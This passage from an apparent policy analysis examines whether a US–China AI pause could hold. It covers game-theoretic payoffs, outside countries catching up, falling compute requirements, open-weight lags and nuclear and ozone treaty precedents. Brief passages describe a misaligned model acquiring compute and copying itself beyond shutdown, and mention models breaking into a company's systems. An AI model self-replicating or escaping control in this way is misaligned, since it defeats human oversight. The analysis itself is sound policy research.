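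An agreement that could hold may also never begin. In Gan's game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every level of monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to advance does best by advancing too. This second equilibrium is common in these models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when a racing state wins. Under its formulas, for equally matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, mutual pausing becomes stable once catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Mutual racing stays stable until catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad. Between the two figures, states that fear catastrophe equally face a trust problem and could end up in either outcome.

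### A third capable country, or a tenth

Gan's model contains only two countries, so the effect of others has to be inferred from its equations. The model covers secret projects in the countries that made the agreement, but not countries outside it, which Scher and colleagues also count as a threat.

An outside country has not agreed to pause, so monitoring does not deter it. If it resembled Gan's follower, it would catch up with the paused pair in 12 months. A country further behind would not take much longer, because diffusion is faster across a wide gap. For an otherwise identical country that is 12 months behind, the equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months. Even if the two members trusted each other completely, they might have to restart long before the end of a three-year pause.

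The members could try to slow the outsider down. In Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Measures on that scale would each delay the outsider by a few months. For a lasting pause, the members would have to cut off most of the outsider's chips and stop it from learning their methods, which would be particularly difficult if they had adopted Plan A's open research.

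A pause might also create new competitors outside the agreement. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who asked whether an agreement between the two powers would need capital controls to stop American investors from funding laboratories, data centres and chip factories in other countries. He also asked whether the government would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. If money and people moved abroad, the third country's own research would speed up, and that part of its progress doesn't fade as it catches up.

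Bringing the third country in would solve that problem but weaken the threat of a restart. Suppose, for illustration, that n equal countries join and that, if one breaks out and the others respond, all of them race and each wins 1/n of the strategic control. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, restarting is worth 0.6 × (1 + 4/n) − 0.8.

| Equal countries in the agreement | Payoff from restarting | Payoff from waiting |
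|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

With three members a country gains nothing by restarting, and with ten it loses heavily. More racers would probably raise the risk of catastrophe above 40 per cent, making a restart even less attractive. Each member might hope that another would respond, and a country thinking of cheating could expect them to think this way. The exact point at which the threat fails depends on invented payoffs, but the more countries have to share a prize, the less reason each has to fight for it.

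A third member might also make monitoring harder to pay for. If every government insisted on doing its own inspections, each would have to watch two others instead of one. That would roughly double each member's cost, and in Gan's main example, doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day. A joint inspectorate would avoid most of the increase because each new member would help fund it, but every member would have to trust the same inspectors.

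Other theorists also expect restraint to be harder with more participants, although they have not worked out how much harder. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that computing power and talent are very concentrated, but think additional capable states would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that smaller states and private companies may be in the race but leaves modeling them to later research.

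The number of countries may matter less than the number of blocs. If ten capable countries formed two alliances, and each alliance shared its gains and coordinated its response, the game would again look roughly like Gan's. But some of the ten might be rivals of both the United States and China, and even an ally would have to believe that Washington or Beijing would share control of a superintelligence once it had one.

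## How the ability to train dangerous models spreads

Gan's equations take as given the number of countries that can train dangerous models. In practice, that number grows as chips, training methods and finished models spread, so a pact between two governments covers less of the danger.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still halt frontier AI development if they came to want to. Barnett works at MIRI, and his example of what a halt would take is a regime like MIRI's draft treaty. He argues that several trends already under way could make such a regime unworkable, and that the world may pass the point of no return before anyone recognises it. His argument also matters to people who only want to slow AI development, because that requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it. It matters less to those who would rely on liability law or companies' own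 reports.

### Barnett's four groups of pathways

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe or substantially help develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
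|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones | Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress continues; new kinds of AI need far less training compute | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | None |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate without people | None | None |
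| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between states changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations |

All five entries in the "almost impossible" column concern methods or models. People can copy these easily, and nobody can take a training method back from everyone who has read about it. By contrast, inspectors can count chips, and a government that has refused inspections can later allow them.

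As the MIRI treaty acknowledges, better training methods weaken any limit on training compute because they produce more capable models with the same compute. Models that become much more capable when they run for longer on each problem would also weaken such a limit, since their training compute would be a poor guide to what they could do.

Barnett thinks that once a developer had trained a dangerous model, even without releasing it, governments would have to control who ran it as well as who trained its successors. The developer could not reassure them by deleting it, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is gone. Training leaves copies on many separate chips and in storage, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. If the model could also acquire computing power and copy itself to new servers, it might be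 impossible to stop. Barnett cites a RAND study that considers high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and he doubts that even these would be sure to work.

The pathways also reinforce each other. Better methods are more dangerous when governments have lost track of many chips, and Barnett thinks any of the three hardware failures could lead directly to a dangerous model. He is more hopeful about politics because he thinks leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would probably also enforce the rules abroad. That seems fair once leaders are ready to act, but he also expects AI companies to grow richer and lobby against restraint, so the decision to restrain them may become harder each year.

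### The frontier and the danger level

The cost of catching up depends on what a developer wants to match. Matching the best model in the world becomes more expensive by a factor of two to three and a half each year, as Woodward and Rogoyski noted, but the cost of reaching a fixed level, such as the one at which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, falls over time.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give some examples. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. They describe the process with a simple formula:

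p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts this money into a number of operations, and f_a converts those operations into p, the model's performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years.

As these functions improve, any given performance costs less to reach, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given budget also buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead too. This is the performance effect. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the data that training requires.

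Matching the first dangerous model can get much cheaper while keeping up with the frontier gets more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that the first dangerous model costs $1 billion to train. Each year after that, spending at the frontier grows two and a half times, while the cost of matching the first model falls by a factor of three or six.

| Years after the first dangerous model | Cost of a frontier model | Cost of matching the first one, falling 3x a year | Cost of matching the first one, falling 6x a year |
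|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $2.5 billion | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $6.3 billion | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $16 billion | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 4 | $39 billion | $12 million | $0.8 million |

After four years, a developer with $12 million is further from the frontier than ever, but it can build the dangerous model. A misaligned model doesn't have to be the best in the world to cause a catastrophe, so a small-group agreement can lose control of dangerous models even while its members have the best ones. Governments that worried mainly about losing a race might still think the agreement a success.

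The example assumes that the leaders keep advancing. If they stopped below the danger level, their lead would stop growing, and outsiders would get closer to both the frontier and the danger level.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of both effects. It combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. With no increase in training compute, better methods would have added about 0.3 a year. At those rates, a developer that had matched GPT-4 and never used more compute would match GPT-5 after about three and a half years. The frontier would have risen nearly twice as far in that time.

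### How long a hundredfold fall takes

Suppose an outsider has one hundredth of the compute that a dangerous model requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the outsider has to wait ln(100)/ln(g) years. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The wait is 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, and 1.1 years if g is 60.

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. If the number needed fell a hundredfold, a model that took 100,000 chips would take 1,000. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the cost of the chips would fall from $3 billion to around $30 million, an amount many governments, companies and large universities could afford.

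Outsiders also buy more chips. If the compute required fell threefold each year and an outsider doubled its compute each year, the gap would shrink sixfold a year, and the wait would be 2.6 years instead of 4.2. But if restrictions on research slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, an outsider with a fixed stock of chips would wait more than 11 years.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The 3x figure comes from a 2024 paper that covers only the pretraining of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It leaves out post-training, when developers teach a model to reason, use tools and follow instructions.

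The 6x figure is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k · log F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because compute varies within a family while the methods stay the same. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on k. The three families separately give about 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

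*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a MIRI post by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index fell between 2023 and 2025. Across 13 scores, it fell by a weighted average factor of about 60 a year, with a median of 16.

These figures rest on a handful of models at each score, and the results for single scores range from about 2x a year to about 30,000x. A critic told Scher that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and that developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. But the critic agreed that 3x was too low. Scher's own estimate for the following year was 20x, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2x and 200x. When both forecast how much compute would be needed to match a particular DeepSeek model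 a year later, Scher's answer implied a 20-fold fall and the critic's a 13-fold fall.

Alibaba released two Qwen models about seven and a half months apart, and the later one did better on tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

### What the estimates leave out

Anson Ho reviewed the whole range of estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that efficiency improves about 10x a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2x and 50x. He doubts that new algorithms explain most of it. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10x a year it would be about a million times more efficient, but the two models' designs are not very different. He thinks better training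 data accounts for much of the gain.

Some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities and needed about 3 per cent of the compute. Ho and colleagues exclude the distilled models they can identify from their calculation, while Scher includes them. Scher's choice suits a study of how capability spreads, since outsiders can distil the leaders' models too.

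Distillation also limits how far his figure applies. He measured how fast others matched a score that some model had already reached. If no developer had built a model above the danger level, nobody could distil one, and the slower estimates would be a better guide to how soon an outsider could get there. An agreement might therefore gain several years if it prevented the first dangerous model, but little more than one year if it came just afterwards.

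Some gains may also be available only to developers with a great deal of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by researchers at MIT FutureTech, compared small models trained with old and new methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The researchers concluded that much of the measured progress may come from using more compute with a few methods whose advantage grows with compute.

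Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly reports a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer at large scale and almost none from some smaller innovations. If this pattern holds, each new method helps a leader more than an outsider with few chips, and the compute requirement would fall more slowly as it approached what a small cluster can supply. The MIT experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, though, so the researchers had to extrapolate to the scale of real models.

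| Yearly fall in compute | What the estimate measures | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2x (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | New algorithms in pretraining, extrapolated from small experiments | 5.7 years |
| 3x (the 2024 paper) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years |
| 6x (Ho and colleagues) | Frontier models across 38 benchmarks, without known distilled models | 2.6 years |
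| 10x (Epoch AI) | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 2.0 years |
| 16x to 60x (Scher) | The least compute that matches an earlier score, with distillation | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

None of these estimates shows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model. The parties to an agreement based on a compute threshold would have to set the initial threshold without knowing this, and then keep lowering it.

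### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer does not have to train a model if someone else publishes one. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the time open-weight models take to match a capability shows how long it stays with the companies that first reach it.

Several measurements put the delay at between about three months and ten:

- On its index of general capability, Epoch AI at first found an average lag of three months behind the best closed models. Its figure for the period since January 2026 was four months.
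- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skill at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
- In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its own cyber index at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model. It used different tests from AISI, so the larger figure does not mean that the gap had widened again.

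These tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on public benchmarks with scores on private ones, which developers cannot train on, and found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag on a public index would be closer to eight months.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, did poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AISI and its American counterpart gave it 41 real software flaws to exploit. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. It did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards,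 so ordinary customers would not have had those results.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. A model that learns mainly from another model's answers could plausibly do well on common tasks but fall short on the rarest and hardest ones.

Even an eight-month lag is much shorter than most of the waits in the table of compute estimates. If developers kept publishing models at the present pace, the public could probably download a dangerous model well before most outsiders could afford to train one.

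### The chips needed to train and to run a model

According to Barnett, a few chips are enough to run a model that took tens of thousands to train. An agreement limited to training therefore covers large clusters, while one that had to contain a published model would also have to cover small clusters in almost every country.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less worried about the publication of model weights. They point out that anyone running a model on a large scale still needs specialised chips, which are usually in large data centres and cost more than most actors can pay, so publishing the weights spreads less capability than it might seem.

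Both can be right, depending on how many copies of a misaligned system a catastrophe would take. A system that had to do the work of thousands of researchers to become dangerous would need a large data centre, which authorities could find and close. If a few copies could acquire more computers by themselves, the initial shortage of chips would offer little protection. Nobody knows which case better describes a future misaligned model, though the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that models can already break into other companies' systems.

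Training no longer has to happen in one place. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one company coordinates several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Large companies already use distributed training, partly because a single site cannot always get enough electricity. By 2025, start-ups had also trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, though these models did worse on tests than others of their size.

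Distributed training methods that reduce the traffic between chips don't reduce the amount of computation. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to keep their lead and export controls on chips to remain useful. But they think distributed training makes it harder for governments to detect and shut down large training runs, so counting large data centers will become a less complete way to find frontier developers.

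Counting chips as they are made should remain practical for longer, because few factories and suppliers are involved. New chipmaking processes have usually taken decades to mature, so a rival supply chain is unlikely to appear soon. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. Finding sold chips is also getting harder as the number of chips in smaller countries grows.

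He therefore wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated through export controls, and to encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. This would put countries that own few chips today at a greater disadvantage than the United States or China. A government that rents depends on its provider, and allied governments learned in June 2026 how quickly an American order could cut off their access to a model.

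### Why the spread may do less harm than feared

The strongest reason for optimism is that the leading companies' models improve too. As the performance effect implies, the company that spends the most will probably encounter each new danger first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time. The leaders and their governments could use that time to study the danger and prepare defences. A company with a stronger model might find and repair flaws in important software before weaker models could exploit them.

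The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. It predicts that open models will stay close to closed ones in coding, where public training data is plentiful.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that defending with stronger models has limits. In some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, attacking may be so much easier than defending that a better model doesn't help enough. Performance can also reach a ceiling, which lets followers catch up. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves it. The lead of frontier models is also short, and according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the narrowing gap leaves defenders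 less time to prepare.

Using stronger models to defend against misaligned AI also requires the leaders' own models to be aligned, or at least reliable enough to guard against others. A pause would use up the advantage this defence depends on, because the leaders' models would stop improving while outsiders caught up. Governments would have to rely more on controlling chips and research during the pause. Continuing development would preserve the advantage but risk a leader's own model causing the catastrophe.

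### Who has to be bound at each stage

A single government could be enough at first. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might need no agreement for a while if export controls and strong protection of model weights preserved its lead, because American law could then govern every frontier developer. With Chinese developers only months behind in 2026, that period would be brief. In practice, the smallest useful group is probably the United States and China, where the companies in the table of frontier developers are based.

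| Stage | Who could cause a catastrophe | Who has to be bound |
|---|---|---|
| No model is dangerous yet, and only the leaders are close | The frontier developers | The developers and their governments, for now the United States and China |
| The leaders can train a dangerous model, and others lack the chips | The leaders, and anyone who steals or receives their weights | Both governments, the states that control chip production, and any state with very large data centres |
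| The compute required has fallen a hundredfold | Anyone with about 1,000 chips and the right skills | Every state where someone owns such a cluster or does research that lowers the requirement |
| Someone has published or stolen the weights, and a few chips can run them | Anyone with those chips | Nearly every state, with controls on small owners as well |

The two governments and the chipmaking countries could constrain most outsiders without their consent by controlling the supply of chips, as long as training a dangerous model took more chips than outsiders already had. If the number needed fell a hundredfold, many outsiders would already have enough, and a ban on new sales would not stop them. The remaining options would be persuading the owners' governments to join or using force against them, as the MIRI draft provides.

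The stages may not come in this order. If a company's model weights were stolen, or it decided to publish them, the world could move from the second row of the table to the last in a day. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so a two-country agreement could still cover their developers. Besides limiting training, it would have to prohibit publishing dangerous weights and require members to protect them against theft.

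## Nuclear and ozone agreements that began with few parties

A two-country agreement on AI would have to gain members before outsiders had enough chips to train a dangerous model, or before somebody published one. Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons and with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Their first plan to control nuclear weapons, which would have bound the whole world, failed. They later built a narrower system that slowed the spread of these weapons but did not stop it. The ozone agreement started with 24 countries in 1987, and every other state eventually joined.

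### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed a way to stop others from building them in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, according to a history by the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. They wanted an international authority to own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and to control its raw materials. The authority would also have done research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, because staff who only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

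Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added "immediate and certain" penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The original report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of the bomb. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, insisted on keeping its veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*, another official history. It also wanted the weapons banned first, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

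Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that froze China in second place would invite the same objection. Another of the works, by Zaidi and Dafoe, also blames Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics for the plan's failure. They note that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered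 proposals that would normally have looked naive. A serious AI accident might create a similar opportunity, but the plan's failure suggests that alarm alone will not win over a rival who is behind.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers

Five states had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature. The treaty lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons and commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty supports their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

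The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the weapons from spreading further. The American and Chinese governments might likewise find it easier to agree to restrain other countries than to restrain themselves. But the treaty did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands more warheads, and a comparable AI agreement would leave the two leading programmes running.

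India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, seven of the main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules, and they published their guidelines in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, as it became known, is not a treaty organisation, and France took part from the start although it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rules these seven governments agreed on affected every country that wanted to buy nuclear equipment.

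The Nuclear Suppliers Group is probably the closest precedent for denying chips to states outside an AI agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed to meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Such a rule can weaken over time. In 2008 the group let its members sell civilian nuclear goods to India, which still had nuclear weapons and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had pressed for the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India.

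### What control of nuclear material achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The first five had all tested a bomb by 1964, 19 years after the first nuclear explosion. In the 62 years since then, only four more states have built nuclear weapons and kept them, and none has done so since North Korea's first test in 2006.

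Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because the material for them is scarce. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so a state that wants a uranium bomb has to build an enrichment plant. But many countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. American and Soviet alliances protected them, and the United States pressed some governments, including South Korea's and Taiwan's, to stop trying. Because no single cause explains the slow spread, it is weak evidence that chip controls alone would work.

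The controls were least effective at stopping the spread of knowledge. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan used the designs in its weapons programme. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using parts from workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia, a country that did not belong to the suppliers' group. American and British intelligence exposed the network in 2003 after following a shipment bound for Libya.

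Libya bought centrifuges and a weapon design but never produced enough fissile material for a bomb, so material remained a bottleneck even after the design had leaked. Chips are a less durable bottleneck for AI, since better methods reduce the number a developer needs. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, drawing on the example of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, expects key ideas about AI to leak even under security as strict as at Los Alamos. Such leaks would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for safety research.

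Inspections could also miss undeclared weapons work. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA checked only the sites and material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

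### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A few large companies, mostly in rich countries, made most of the world's supply, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter.

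Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Under *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, the protocol could take effect with only eleven ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The original limits would have halved CFC use. Later changes required rich countries to stop producing and using CFCs by the mid-1990s and all countries to stop by 2010.

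The protocol limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A member therefore could not meet its limits by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals. UNEP's *Article 4* also required members to ban CFC imports from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and required developing members to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties from 1993. Another provision covered products that contain CFCs. A ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them never took effect because experts judged it impracticable, as the economist Scott Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

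Poorer countries had less reason to join. India planned to increase its production and use of CFCs and at first stayed out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Developing countries that joined had ten extra years to make their cuts, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund covered their compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007, Barrett reports. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success to the principles of fairness to poorer countries, flexibility and accountability.

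### Barrett's account of why states joined

Barrett asks why any country would join when it could let others protect the ozone layer. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty, meaning one that no member gains by leaving. The limit depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

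Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) give an example with invented numbers in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. Each of five countries can keep 5 units for itself or make a contribution that gives 2 units to every country, including itself. Each country gets 10 units if all contribute and 5 if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a country is 3 units better off by not contributing.

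A treaty without trade measures would stop at three members. Three contributors get 6 each, which is better than the 5 each would get without a treaty. If one left, the other two would get only 4 each, so the treaty would collapse. A fourth country would not want to join, because it gets 11 by staying out and 8 by joining. The limit would still be three if there were 200 countries.

Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 3 units and that members and outsiders stop trading with each other. If three other countries are already members, a country that joins gets 8 units from the four contributions and 9 from trade with three partners, for a total of 17. If it stays out, it keeps its own 5 units and gets 6 from the three members' contributions and 3 from trade with the one other outsider, for a total of 14.

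| Other countries that have joined | Joining, if each trading partner is worth 3 | Staying out | Joining, if each is worth 1 | Staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

When trade is worth more, every outsider does better by joining once three others have joined, but when it is worth less, all four others must have joined first. Below that tipping point, every member would rather leave, so a group that starts too small could lose members instead of attracting them.

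A treaty can protect early signatories by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol's entry requirement this way. They also tested the idea with students, who played for a few euros in groups of five. In the game with less valuable trade, fewer than half the groups succeeded when a single player could impose the trade link on everyone. When the link needed four votes and bound those who voted for it, three-quarters of the groups adopted it and succeeded, while the rest never tried. The results show that coordination can fail even when everyone would gain from it, though governments may behave differently from students.

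The treaty's history fits the theory. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Ulrich Wagner's estimate in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* as evidence that early ratifications led to others because of the trade ban. Barrett adds that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Outsiders believed members would carry it out because members wanted to keep CFC production from moving abroad.

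Heal and Kunreuther use the term "tipping set" for a small group whose actions make it worthwhile for everyone else to follow. An AI agreement between the United States and China would attract others in this way only if membership gave them enough of something they valued, such as chips, access to models or trade.

### Nuclear weapons, CFCs and AI compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
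|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | One state in 1945, five by 1964, nine now | A few large chemical companies | About nine leading developers, in two countries |
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None; members limited the chemicals themselves | Advanced chips, from a few factories |
| Detectability | Tests and large plants are easy to find, small centrifuge plants are not | Instruments can measure the chemicals in the air | Large data centres are easy to find, small clusters and research are not |
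| Substitutes | Alliances for security, monitored reactors for electricity | Replacement chemicals from the same companies | Existing models and specialised systems, which do only part of the work |
| Copying the dangerous product | People can copy designs but not material | People can copy the formula, but every tonne needs a factory | Anyone with the weights can copy a model at almost no cost |

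Like nuclear weapons and CFCs, AI began with few producers. It also resembles nuclear weapons in depending on a scarce input, in this case chips. Chips give an AI agreement a natural basis for trade restrictions, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members had to create one by linking CFC limits to trade in CFCs.

Detecting violations was much easier for ozone than it would be for AI. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Air samples helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so an AI agreement would rely more on chip records, inspectors and informants.

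CFCs also had good substitutes. Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the old one. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries and were large enough to justify some influential states acting alone. The equivalent for AI would be a cheap and reliable way to align a powerful model. Without one, developers who comply have to give up capability they cannot replace.

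Copying matters even more because one stolen or published copy of a misaligned model could be enough for a catastrophe. Ozone loss, by contrast, grows with total emissions, so a country that cheated on 2 per cent of world production did roughly 2 per cent of the damage, and the other members had years to detect the cheating. AI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, except that a thief who copies a bomb design still needs the fissile material.

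### How far the comparison carries

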